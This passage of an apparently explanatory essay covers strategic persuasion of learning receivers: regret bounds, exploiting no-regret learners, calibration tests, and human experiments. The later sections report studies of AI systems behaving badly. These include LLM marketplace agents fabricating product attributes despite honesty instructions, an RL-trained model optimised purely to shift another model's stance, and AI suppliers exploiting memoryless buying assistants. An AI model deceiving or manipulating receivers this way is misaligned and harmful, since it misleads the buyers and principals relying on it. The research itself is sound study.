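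regret = max over d of Σ_t [u(ω_t, d(m_t)) − u(ω_t, a_t)]

swap regret = max over d of Σ_t [u(ω_t, d(m_t, a_t)) − u(ω_t, a_t)]

In the first line, the replacement d depends only on the message. In the second, it can also depend on what the learner did.

A market stall shows the difference between regret and swap regret. Each day the owner stocks umbrellas, sunglasses or nothing. The right stock earns 1, the wrong stock loses 1, and an empty stall earns 0. Over ten rainy and ten sunny days, she stocks nothing whenever it rains, and on the sunny days she stocks sunglasses five times and umbrellas five times. She earns 0 in total. Any single choice repeated for all 20 days would also have earned 0, so she has no regret. But she would have earned 10 more by stocking umbrellas on all the days she stocked nothing, and another 10 by stocking sunglasses on all the days she stocked umbrellas, so her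 swap regret is 20.

A learner has low regret, or is "no-regret" in computer science, if its average regret per period goes to zero as T grows, whatever the sender does. Lin and Chen show that a learner can easily achieve this by running a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each message. Its total regret then grows in proportion to √T, even if it sees only the payoffs of the actions it took. It can also achieve low swap regret at a similar rate.

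Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) point out in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that low regret and low swap regret coincide when the learner has only two actions. Swap regret then adds only one replacement, exchanging the two actions everywhere, and the gain from this is the sum of the gains from always taking one and always taking the other. An app that can only buy or refuse therefore has low swap regret whenever it has low regret.

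### The seller gets its commitment payoff without commitment

Deng and colleagues prove that, in a long enough game against any low-regret learner, a player can earn an average payoff as close as it likes to its commitment payoff by repeating a slightly safer version of its best committed strategy.

For the online seller, let p be the share of items called "good" that really are good. Each of these items is worth 2p − 1 to the buyer on average. If the app's average regret is at most δ, it can refuse such items in at most δ/(2p − 1) of all periods. The seller calls every good item good, so it says "good" in μ/p of all periods and sells at least

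μ/p − δ/(2p − 1)

items per period. If p is close to 1/2, the app can refuse many items with hardly any regret. A higher p makes refusals costlier, but the seller must then tell fewer lies. Lin and Chen calculate that the best compromise guarantees it

2μ − 2√(2μδ) + δ

The seller cannot do much better than its commitment payoff either. The app could have earned zero by refusing everything, so the buyers' average loss is at most δ. Per period, they buy at most 1/3 good items on average and therefore at most 1/3 + δ bad ones, which limits average sales to 2/3 + δ.

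| App's average regret (δ) | Seller's safest lying rate | Guaranteed sales per period | Highest possible sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38% | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 46% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 0.0001 | 49% | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Lin and Chen prove bounds of this kind for persuasion in general. Let U* be the commitment payoff, B the largest size of any of the sender's payoffs and p₀ the prior probability of the least likely state. Let G be a margin such that, for every action, there is some belief at which it beats all the others by at least G. If T is large enough, a sender can guarantee itself at least

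U* − 4B √[(1 + 2/p₀)/G] × √(regret/T)

and against a learner with low swap regret it can earn at most

U* + 2B (1 + 2/p₀)/G × (swap regret/T)

The sender can secure the first amount with one fixed rule, knowing only an upper bound on the learner's regret. The second limit holds even if the sender knows the learner's algorithm and changes its rule every period. For the online seller, B and G are 1 and p₀ is 1/3, so the general bounds are 2/3 − 10.6√δ and 2/3 + 14s, where s is the average swap regret. These are much looser than the figures in the table, but they have the same form. Lin and Chen also show that the square root is unavoidable. Whatever the sender does, some learner with low swap regret will keep the sender's payoff below U* by a constant multiple of √δ.

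Low swap regret limits the sender because the learner's own action can be treated as part of the message. If the learner's swap regret is low, then over all the periods in which it heard "good" and bought, buying was nearly the best response to the average quality in those periods. The same is true of every other combination of message and action. The history therefore looks almost as if a committed sender had sent these combinations as messages and the receiver had responded correctly, and no committed sender can earn more than U*.

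The limit applies only if the learner has no private information. Lin and Chen cite earlier work on auctions and other games in which a strategic player earns much more from privately informed learners, even those with low swap regret.

### Early buyers gain and later ones pay

The seller can earn almost 2/3 of a sale per period from the app, twice its limit with buyers who know its motives and see its full record. The app uses only past results, so it acts on the claims of a seller with a good record even if the seller is about to exploit it.

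Suppose the seller tells the truth for the first half of the periods and calls everything good for the second half. In the first half, it makes 1/3 of a sale per period on average, and each item the app buys improves the record of "good". In the second half, buying loses the app 1/3 per period on average, so the record worsens, but the app's total from buying stays above zero until almost the end. The app therefore keeps buying, and the seller sells every item in the second half. The seller's average over both halves is (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3 of a sale per period, the same as if it had lied about half of its bad items throughout.

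The app has almost no regret in either case. But when the seller builds trust first, the early buyers gain 1/3 each on average and the later ones lose 1/3 each. A buyer who reasons correctly can't expect to lose by listening to the seller. Low regret gives buyers this protection only as a group, because regret compares the app's overall results with those of fixed responses, one of which is ignoring the seller. A single long-lived buyer would break even over time, but a short-lived buyer who arrives in the second half has no earlier gains to offset her loss.

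### Learners that follow past averages

With three or more actions, a learner can have low regret and high swap regret, and the sender can then earn more than its commitment payoff. The best-studied learners of this kind are mean-based, a class that Mark Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2018. For each message, a mean-based learner tracks the total that each action would have earned so far. If an action's total is more than γT below the highest total, the learner chooses that action with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as T grows. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including Multiplicative Weights, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader and EXP3.

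Deng and colleagues show the problem in a simple game without messages. The strategic player chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the strategic player's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the strategic player could commit, it would choose each row half of the time. The learner would respond with Right, and the strategic player would average 0. Against a mean-based learner, it does better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The learner soon settles on Left, which earns it a tiny amount each time. Shortly after the switch to Bottom, the total for Left falls below zero. The total for Middle rises from −T/2 during the second half and reaches zero only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for nearly all of the second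 half, and the strategic player earns 2 each time, for an average of about 1 over the whole game.

Lin and Chen adapt this game to persuasion, with a commitment payoff of 0 and an average of about 1/2 for a sender that swaps the meanings of its two messages halfway through. (Their argument requires a payoff of 0 in one cell where the paper's table has −2.)

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) gives another example of persuasion, retold here as a story about investment. Every day an app bets on the market for a new client. It can bet everything on a rise or a fall, or make a hedged bet in either direction. A full bet earns the client 8 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, while a hedged bet earns 7 if it is right and 3 if it is wrong. A client who knew the odds would bet everything if one direction had at least a 75% chance, and would hedge otherwise.

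An adviser sends signals to the app and earns 2 from any full bet. From a hedged bet, the adviser earns 4 if the bet is wrong and nothing if it is right. The market moves in the same direction as the day before with probability 80%, so the adviser knows that the chance of a rise is 80% after a rise and 20% after a fall. A client who knows the signalling rule hedges only in a direction she thinks is at least as likely as the other. Her hedged bets are therefore wrong at most half the time, and the adviser earns at most 2 from them on average. The adviser's commitment payoff is therefore 2.

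For the first half of the game, the adviser says "low" when the chance of a rise is 20% and "high" when it is 80%. The app learns to bet everything on a fall after "low" and on a rise after "high". Then the adviser swaps the labels, so the market rises 80% of the time after "low", but the app's record still contains the earlier days. The recorded frequency of rises after "low" climbs from 20%, passes 25% after one eleventh of the second half and reaches 50% only at the end. Between those two points, the app makes hedged bets on a fall, which are wrong 80% of the time. The same happens in reverse after "high".

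| Stage | Share of all periods | Adviser's average payoff | Clients' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, full bets | 1/2 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Swapped labels, app still makes full bets | 1/22 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Swapped labels, app makes hedged bets | 10/22 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Whole game | 1 | 28/11, or about 2.55 | 5 |

The app has no regret, because the best fixed response to each label would also have earned 5. Its swap regret is large, however. Replacing every hedged bet with a full bet in the opposite direction would have raised the payoff in those periods from 3.8 to 6.4, an average gain of about 1.2 per period over the whole game. As with the shopping app, clients on average do as well as if they had ignored the adviser, but those in the second half get only 3.6 instead of 5.

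A learner can avoid this by using an algorithm with low swap regret, and Deng and colleagues note that a low-regret algorithm can be efficiently converted into one with low swap regret. It is harder to work out how much a strategic player can gain from a mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's running totals as a point in space, where each region corresponds to one of the learner's actions. The strategic player steers this point through the regions, looking for the most profitable path. They could not say how to find the best path, or even whether a computer can always find it.

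*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies the computational side of the problem. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) includes an example based on matching pennies, a game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. The surplus from strategic play in this example is at most of order √T, so the average surplus per period goes to zero. This fits an earlier result by Deng and colleagues that in such games, no strategy against a low-regret learner beats the commitment payoff by more than a vanishing amount. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a strategic player that has to explore. The learner can accept some regret to act against this exploration, while keeping its total regret within a budget it sets itself.

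### Can a statistical test protect the learner?

The app could require the seller to state the probability that each item is good and check these forecasts against the results, instead of learning what each message means. Forecasts are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that, for example, half of the items with a 50% forecast turn out to be good.

Jain and Perchet study receivers who use such a test. The receivers compare each forecast the sender has used with how often the event happened when the sender used it. They then average these gaps, weighting each by how often the sender used that forecast. If the average is within a set tolerance, the sender passes, and the receiver believes the next forecast and does what is best for himself today. If the sender fails, it incurs a penalty in that period. The tolerance shrinks over time, but slowly enough that an honest sender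 rarely fails.

They illustrate the test with ten days of weather, five of them rainy. An honest forecaster says 80% on five days, four of which are rainy, and 20% on the other five, one of which is rainy. A vaguer forecaster says 60% on five days, three of which are rainy, and 40% on the other five, two of which are rainy. Both pass. A third forecaster fails by saying 100% on the days when the honest one says 80%, and 0% on the days when the honest one says 20%.

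The online seller can pass the test by forecasting 50% for every item that its best committed rule would call good and 0% for the rest. That rule calls all the good items and half of the bad ones good. Half of the items with a 50% forecast are good and none of those with a 0% forecast are, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Buyers purchase at 50%, so the seller gets its full commitment payoff and buyers get no surplus.

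Jain and Perchet prove that this holds generally when the state follows a stable random process. If failing the test lowers the sender's payoff enough, an informed sender's highest possible payoff equals what it would get by committing to its best signalling rule. The test therefore replaces commitment, as message quotas do in Jain's model, but the quotas require no information about past states.

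The general proof requires a heavy penalty because in some games a sender could gain by failing occasionally, but refusing to buy is enough to deter the online seller. For the seller to pass, at least half of the items with forecasts of 50% or more must be good. Only a third of all items are good, so at most two thirds can get such a forecast.

### What calibration rules out

A sender that wants to pass the test can make its forecasts less informative than its truthful ones, but not more informative. Jain and Perchet show that forecasts can pass in the long run if and only if the sender could produce them by pooling some of the cases in its truthful forecasts and announcing the average for each pool (a mean-preserving contraction). The seller cannot forecast 50% for every item, since only a third of the items would be good. It also cannot forecast 100% for an item unless it is almost certain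 that the item is good.

The test also stops the adviser from swapping its labels. If "low" means a 20% chance of a rise, the recorded frequency of rises after "low" moves away from 20% as soon as the swap begins, and the adviser eventually fails the test. A receiver who follows calibrated forecasts takes the same action each time she hears a given forecast, so her regret and swap regret are the same. Jain and Perchet prove that she has no regret in the long run. The test thus keeps the sender from earning more than its commitment payoff, but does not make it share the benefit.

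Their example of a financial platform shows how much information a sender can hold back. The true chance that the market is in a good state is always either 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on the platform longer, while precise ones improve its reputation. With suitable weights on these two aims, the platform does best by announcing only 15% and 85%, and giving the forecast for the opposite case one time in nine. Users can't detect this from the results, because the market is in a good state on 85% of the days when the platform announces 85%.

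A sender can also pass the test even if it knows nothing. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can produce calibrated forecasts for any sequence of events. An online seller that couldn't tell good items from bad ones could forecast 33% for every item and pass, though it would make no sales.

The test works as described only if receivers apply it mechanically. Jain and Perchet's receivers have no prior and don't think about the sender's motives. Buyers who knew those motives and saw the full record would refuse whenever the seller could misstate the next forecast and still pass the test. A test over a hundred reviews fails for the same reason. Jain and Perchet leave open which other statistical tests would make truthful forecasts the sender's best choice.

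## What have experiments and field data shown?

The online seller's problem is easy to turn into a laboratory game. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) used an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. A computer draws a ball, the sender sends a message about its colour, and the receiver guesses the colour. The receiver earns $2 if she is right, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red. A red ball thus stands for a good item. The prior probability of red is 1/3, and the receiver should guess red if she thinks the probability is at least 1/2.

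In each round, the sender first chose a signalling rule, which the receiver could see. The sender then learned the colour and could secretly change what to say about it. The receiver's message came from the announced rule with probability ρ and from the secret revision otherwise. She knew ρ but not which of the two had produced her message. Fréchette and colleagues set ρ at 20%, 80% or 100%. In half of the treatments, senders could send any message, including a lie, and in the other half they could only report the true colour or say nothing.

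The 384 participants were all students at New York University, and each took part in one of the six treatments. They kept the same role for 25 paid rounds, with a new random partner each time, and learned the outcome after every round. The main analysis uses the last ten rounds.

Because partners changed at random, no sender could build a reputation. But Fréchette and colleagues point out that ρ can also be read as the probability that the sender is a type that would never exploit the chance to revise. Each treatment then resembles a single meeting with a sender, and the higher ρ is, the better the sender's reputation. The experiment can show how people respond to a given level of trust, but not how a sender earns it.

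### Commitment helps or hurts receivers, depending on the rules

When lying is allowed, receivers should learn more as commitment increases. At ρ = 20%, even a sender that announced complete honesty would call 80% of blue balls "red", because it would lie whenever it could revise. After hearing "red", the receiver would believe the ball is red with probability only 0.38, so she should guess blue whatever she hears. At ρ = 80%, the sender can make up for its later lies by announcing a more honest rule, under which it calls 3/8 of blue balls "red". Its overall lying rate should then be 0.8 × 3/8 + 0.2 × 1 = 1/2, the same as under full commitment.

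When senders can only tell the truth or stay silent, commitment should make receivers worse informed. Suppose the sender wants the receiver to guess that a ball is red. A sender with little commitment will always show a red ball, so receivers infer that silence means blue. A fully committed sender can promise to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones. When the sender is silent, the receiver then thinks red and blue are equally likely and guesses red, so the sender does as well as if it could lie.

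Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information the sender conveyed by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make after seeing the messages. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless, 1 if they reveal the colour fully, and 1/2 under the best rule the sender could commit to.

| Treatment | Commitment (ρ) | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
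|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Lying allowed | 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Lying allowed | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Truth or silence | 20% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Truth or silence | 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Truth or silence | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment had opposite effects depending on whether senders could lie, as the theory predicted. This is good evidence for the theory because few other explanations would predict that pattern. The same senders also behaved differently in the two stages. At ρ = 80% with lying allowed, the average correlation was 0.43 for their announced rules and 0.02 for their secret revisions. When they could not lie, it was 0.83 for announced rules and 0.99 for revisions.

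The sizes of the effects fit the theory less well. Under full commitment, the theory predicts that a ban on lying makes no difference to what receivers learn, but the ban raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.77. Requiring verifiable evidence may therefore protect receivers even from a sender that can commit, because real senders are worse at hiding information than the theory assumes.

### Some senders ignore their commitment

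The main reason for this gap seems to be that some senders behave as if nothing bound them. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness. They used a standard clustering method to sort the strategies senders chose at ρ = 80% with lying allowed:

| Typical strategy | Share of observed strategies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a partly honest rule, then lies when revising | 46% | 0.51 |
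| Says "red" about everything in both stages | 30% | 0.01 |
| Mostly avoids lying | 9% | 0.64 |
| No clear pattern | 15% | 0.20 |

The senders in the second row earn nothing from a receiver who reasons correctly, because such a receiver guesses blue after an announcement like theirs. If they had announced that they would be honest, and still lied whenever they could revise, the receiver would have guessed red 47% of the time. The best announcement would have raised this to 67%.

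When senders could not lie, a third of the strategies were commitment-blind. Senders using these strategies showed every red ball and said nothing about blue ones, so receivers learned almost everything. Commitment blindness therefore gives receivers more information when senders cannot lie, although it gives them less when lying is allowed.

Neither an aversion to lying nor generosity explains this pattern well. Honest people would have raised the correlation when lying was allowed, but it was below the prediction. A generous sender would not say "red" about everything, since a more honest rule would have earned both sides more. Fréchette and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which people make a mistake less often the more it reduces their earnings. When the available choices are the clustered strategies, the model reproduces 70–80% of the gap. The experiment does not show why some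 senders ignore their commitment. They may misunderstand it or expect receivers to ignore it, or they may just copy what they plan to do in the second stage.

The commitment payoff may therefore overstate what an inexperienced person achieves, even when a computer enforces the rule. A firm or an optimising algorithm may do better than a student with 25 rounds of practice, but the experiment included neither.

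### Receivers respond, but not sharply

Receivers took the strength of commitment into account. Under full commitment, they guessed red more often when the announced rule made the message more convincing. At ρ = 20%, the announced rule hardly affected their guesses.

However, receivers did not switch from blue to red exactly at a belief of 1/2. Most had their own threshold and followed it fairly consistently. Some were harder to persuade than a Bayesian and others easier. In preliminary figures that Fréchette and colleagues presented in 2017, when the correct belief rose by 10 percentage points, red guesses rose by only about 5.5 points, under full commitment with lying allowed. Receivers also overreacted to the wording. At the same correct belief, they guessed red 15 points less often after the message "blue" than after "red".

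These differences soften the sharp threshold in the online seller example. If the seller lies about slightly more than half of its bad items, it loses some sales instead of all of them, and if it lies less, it gains some. Fréchette and colleagues estimated how receivers responded and calculated the sender's best rule against them. That rule had a correlation of 0.60, which corresponds to lying about 37% of blue balls, approximately, instead of 50%. It would give a Bayesian receiver a small surplus, about 0.09 in the units of the online seller example. Receivers with varied thresholds may therefore get more honest advice than identical perfect reasoners would.

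On average, senders did not take advantage of this and gave less information than the Bayesian prediction. In the 2017 figures, fully committed senders said "red" for about 74% of red balls and 44% of blue ones. A receiver who knew only these averages would have put the probability of a red ball at 0.46 after hearing "red" and should have guessed blue. The real receivers could see each sender's rule, so they could respond to informative rules and ignore the rest.

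In a further treatment in the online supplement by Fréchette and colleagues, receivers needed a belief of 3/4 to guess red. Under the best committed rule, the sender then lies about only one blue ball in six. According to the 2017 figures, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.45, while the theory predicts a rise from 0.50 to 0.79. More demanding receivers seem to get better information, but the improvement is much smaller than a calculating sender would give them.

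Earlier experiments studied one-shot communication without commitment. Fréchette and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang in which senders told the truth more often than theory predicts and receivers trusted them too much. In a 1999 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, theory predicted no trade, but communication led to additional trade, partly because buyers were too credulous. In theory, receivers who know how messages are produced cannot lose on average by listening, but the receivers in these experiments did not seem to know this.

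### What happens when the sender has a future?

Repeated interaction does not always make people more honest. *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (2020) reports an experiment on repeated cheap talk in which honest communication could be an equilibrium. The results were closer to babbling, where messages carry no information, even though senders in one-shot experiments usually reveal more than theory predicts. The two sides failed to agree on how to divide the gains from sharing information. Honesty emerged when they could coordinate on giving the sender an "information rent", a share of those gains in return for telling the truth.

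Short-lived receivers would find that solution hard to use, because only their successors would benefit from the rent they paid. But the two sides also have less to bargain over when receivers always do what is best for them at the moment. The experiment therefore does not show whether short-lived receivers would do better or worse than the long-lived ones it studied.

Concern for reputation can even discourage honesty if the reputation is for being well informed. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) describes an experiment in which a reporter with private information about an uncertain event sends a message, and an evaluator then compares the message with what happened to judge how good the reporter's information is. Misreporting was common, even when telling the truth could have been an equilibrium.

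Suppose the prior probability of rain is 90%, and a forecaster's private signal, which is right 70% of the time, points to a dry day. The probability of a dry day is still only

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.21

A forecaster who wants to look accurate is therefore tempted to say "rain" and withhold his signal. If rain and dry weather were initially equally likely, the same signal would make a dry day 70% likely, and he would look most accurate by reporting it. Consistent with this, an earlier version of the paper by Meloso and colleagues reports that people were more truthful when the event was more uncertain. They were also more truthful when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth.

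The online seller faces a different temptation from the forecaster, because buyers doubt the seller's honesty rather than its competence. A record of whether claims matched outcomes discourages the seller from lying, but it can lead a forecaster to hide an unusual signal. Neither experiment tests whether successive short-lived receivers who see a public record can keep a patient sender honest, which is the central case in the reputation models.

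### Brokerages that had to publish their totals

Brokerages come closer to that case because they issue recommendations for many years to a changing group of investors, and these are easy to compare with later share prices. From 2002, new US rules required brokerages to publish how their ratings were divided between "buy", "hold" and "sell". "Buy" ratings fell from 60% to 42% of the total, a change that Brad Barber and co-authors examined in 2006 and Ohad Kadan and co-authors examined in 2009.

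Lin and Liu's model of credible persuasion suggests why publishing the totals might matter. Suppose 30% of stocks deserve a "buy" and all of them receive one. If 60% of all ratings are "buys", half of those "buys" are deserved. If only 42% are "buys", the deserved proportion rises to 0.30/0.42, or 71%. An investor who can see the totals can judge how likely a "buy" is to be deserved, provided she trusts the brokerage to give the rating to the best stocks first. If the brokerage assigned ratings at random, only 30% of the "buys" would be deserved in either case.

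The study by Kadan and co-authors offers some support for the favourable reading. It finds that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. This would happen if brokerages had stopped recommending some doubtful shares and rated them "hold" instead, since "hold" would then cover a wider range of quality.

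But publication was only one of several changes. The rules also restricted contact between analysts and investment bankers seeking business from the companies being rated, and in 2003 regulators settled with large investment banks over the same conflict of interest. These measures weakened the motive to give undeserved "buys", so they could have produced the same pattern even if nobody had read the published totals. Many brokerages also switched from five rating levels to three, which makes earlier and later ratings harder to compare.

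Timing is another difficulty. Barber and co-authors found that the share of "buys" had been falling since mid-2000, about two years before the rule and around the time technology shares collapsed. They attribute the decline at least partly to the rule. The fall from 60% to 42% is consistent with visible totals restraining a sender, but it cannot show how much of the decline the totals caused. A stronger test would compare brokerages that had to publish with similar ones that did not.

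### High ratings and missing bad news

Online platforms usually show buyers a summary of a seller's past. Best and Quigley find that this kind of record can support either honest or misleading advice. Many of these summaries are very favourable. Georgios Zervas, Davide Proserpio and John Byers reported in 2015 that nearly 95% of properties on Airbnb had an average rating of 4.5 or 5 stars out of 5.

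Such figures do not measure dishonesty directly. Ratings may be high because poor properties leave the site, because guests choose places that suit them, or because unhappy guests do not leave ratings. The last possibility matters most to a buyer trying to learn from the record. As in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, she can infer little from a high score unless she also knows how often bad experiences go unreported.

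Buyers often fail to treat missing evidence as bad news. In theory they should, because a seller with good verifiable evidence would show it. Fréchette and colleagues cite two field studies, by Alan Mathios on nutrition labels and by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie on restaurant hygiene grades, in which businesses did not disclose everything, although the theory predicts they would. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Jin and co-authors in which receivers were not suspicious enough when senders said nothing, and senders withheld more information than the theory predicts because they gained by doing so.

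### Language models that persuade other language models

Several research groups have put language models into persuasion games. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used 475 cases from collections of debates and arguments. In each case, one model tried to persuade another to support a claim. The receiver rated its support from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support) after either a single message or three rounds of conversation.

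DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was the most persuasive sender when the receiver was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from July 2024. It moved the receiver's position by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. The corresponding shifts were 0.14 and 1.04 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and 0.06 and 0.62 points for GPT-4o (May 2024). The one-message figures are the relevant ones for a short-lived receiver who hears one message and then decides.

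The choice of receiver mattered at least as much as the choice of sender. These are the average movements with DeepSeek-R1 as the sender:

| Receiver | Released | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | May 2024 | 1.48 | 1.81 |

Two Bayesians with the same prior and the same understanding of the sender should respond to the same message in the same way. After one message, Mistral-7B's beliefs shifted more than six times as far as Llama-3.1-8B's. The models may have started with different priors, which would explain some of the difference, but it would be surprising if both were updating correctly.

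Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B. The reviewers judged that the receiver's views generally changed in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This is weaker than a test of Bayes' rule, because nobody can calculate the correct posterior. Claims about controversial topics have no agreed prior, and the senders did not follow a known signalling rule.

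If a receiver knows that the sender will argue for a claim whatever the facts, Bayes' rule implies that its beliefs after the message should, on average, equal its prior. The experiment could still test this property, and all three receivers moved towards the claim on average in all four collections of arguments. This doesn't prove that they made a mistake, because positions on a seven-point scale are not probabilities and the chosen claims may have had better arguments than the receivers expected. Asking the same sender to argue against each claim would help to separate these explanations. A receiver that moved 1.5 points towards whichever side it heard would be giving too much weight to a biased sender's arguments.

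### Training a more persuasive sender

Cheng and You also trained a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B from September 2024, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward depended only on how far the receiver moved towards the claim. After training on about 2,700 cases, the sender's average gain over three rounds against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Against two receivers not used in training, the gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 for Mistral-7B, but only from 0.80 to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

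The trained sender had therefore learned something that worked on more than one receiver. This matters because a long-lived sender can practise on early receivers and use what it learns on later ones. It is unclear from the results whether the sender improved by choosing better information or by wording it more effectively. Cheng and You found that the larger senders varied their messages more over a conversation, and took this as a sign that the senders were adapting what they disclosed. But two messages can carry the same information in different words, so this is only indirect evidence of a better signalling rule.

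### Models asked to reason like game theorists

*Information Bargaining* tested whether language models can solve persuasion problems when the rules and payoffs are spelled out. Of its 87 settings, 62 had known solutions, and the researchers used those to select models for the other 25. They instructed every model to be rational and self-interested, and ran each setting 12 times.

| Model | Correlation with the known solutions |
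|---|---|
| o3 (version of April 2025) | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (first released in December 2024) | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 0.28 |

Only o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem step by step before answering, passed the selection. Both then played repeated persuasion games with the same payoffs as the online seller's, where the two sides' average payoffs add up to 2/3. When the same side always proposed the signalling rule, o3 agreed to proposals that gave the proposer 0.66 on average and left the other side almost nothing. When the two sides took turns to propose, the final proposer averaged 0.49. Complete honesty would split the payoffs equally, giving each side 1/3.

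A short-lived receiver is in the first of these positions, since she will not be there for a later turn. As a receiver, o3 followed the theory, which holds that even an offer worth almost nothing is worth accepting. The students in the urn experiment were less predictable, and a sender facing them would have done better to offer more. A model that follows the theory could therefore be easier to exploit than a group of people, at least for a sender that can commit to a rule.

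These results show what the models can compute when instructed, but not how they behave otherwise. The same caution applies to *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), where the prompt for a Bayesian receiver includes the sender's signalling rule and instructions to apply Bayes' rule and maximise expected payoff. A model used as a shopping assistant would seldom receive the seller's signalling rule or an instruction to assume that the seller is strategic, so it would have to infer the seller's motives from the situation.

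### Can results about people be carried over to models?

Cheng and You cite separate research on AI persuading people. In 2024 studies by Esin Durmus and colleagues and by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, arguments written by language models were about as persuasive as human ones. These studies measure how far people's opinions move, but without a known prior and a known signalling rule, they cannot show whether those opinions moved too far.

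Researchers also cannot safely use a model's reaction to predict a person's. Durmus and colleagues found that models' persuasiveness scores did not agree well with people's judgements. A sender that persuades Mistral-7B may therefore fail to persuade people.

The comparisons in Cheng and You vary the sender, the receiver, the amount of training and the number of rounds, but not what the receiver knows about the sender's interests or past accuracy. Researchers could test the effect of that knowledge with the online seller example. They could show a model the seller's interests and a long record of its claims and results, then ask whether to buy the next item the seller calls good. If the seller had called 45% of its bad items good, the correct probability that the next item is good would be about 0.53, and the model should buy. At 55%, the probability would be about 0.48, and the model should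 refuse. A model that bought in both cases, or that bought just as often with no record at all, would give a patient sender no reason to protect its reputation.

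## What limits the exposure of short-horizon AI systems?

Suppose a manufacturer uses an assistant built on a language model to buy spare parts. The assistant starts each order with no memory of earlier orders, reads the supplier's description of the batch, buys or declines, and stops. Its developer trained it with rewards that each covered a single order. The supplier hopes to sell to the manufacturer for years and uses its own AI agent to write the descriptions.

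The supplier is the patient sender, and each order brings a new short-lived receiver. As in the online seller example, one batch in three suits the order, and the firm gains 1 from a suitable batch and loses 1 from an unsuitable one. The example would work equally well if the assistant were reading search results, the output of a software tool, notes in a shared memory or a message from another agent, as long as somebody with a longer horizon controlled part of what it read.

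Researchers have tested pieces of this case, but none of the experiments below pairs a patient sender with a long series of fresh language models with known odds. The claims about the assistant here are therefore inferences from the theory, except where a named study tested them.

### Does the assistant meet the theory's conditions?

A receiver who reasons correctly cannot expect to lose by listening, but the proof assumes that her prior is correct. To have a correct prior, the assistant would have to know that a third of the batches suit the firm's orders. Its training data are unlikely to contain that figure, so unless the firm supplies it, the assistant starts from general impressions of suppliers and products.

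Such impressions can mislead. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in which language models chose one of eight products on a page. They shuffled the positions at random, so a product's position was unrelated to its quality. Claude Sonnet 4 still chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner, where the model chose it 4.5% of the time. The top row often holds better products on real shopping sites, and the models may have applied that pattern to a page where it didn't hold.

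The assistant also needs information about what the supplier wants and how often it lies. It may have some evidence of the supplier's motives, such as an advertising label. In the mock shop, a "sponsored" tag cut a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model, so the models discounted advertising a little. An "overall pick" tag from the platform raised that 10% chance to between 20% and 43%. Whether a platform deserves that much trust depends on its interests, and a platform that earns a share of sellers' surplus may favour the sellers.

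The lying rate is harder to know, because suppliers don't announce it and it may change with competition. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where language models wrote the product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models made up product attributes at rates of 63–80%, despite instructions to be honest. If the supplier's agent called unsuitable batches suitable that often, the assistant should put the probability that a batch is suitable at only 0.38 to 0.44 after a favourable description, and it should decline.

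A record of past claims and their outcomes would show how often the sender lies, but an assistant with an empty memory has no such record unless someone provides it. A marketplace's own data may not be enough. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market for testing AI agents, counts a transaction as completed once both sides confirm it, which does not establish that the buyer received the promised item. Agents in the simulation could complete a sale while making unsupported claims about stock and condition.

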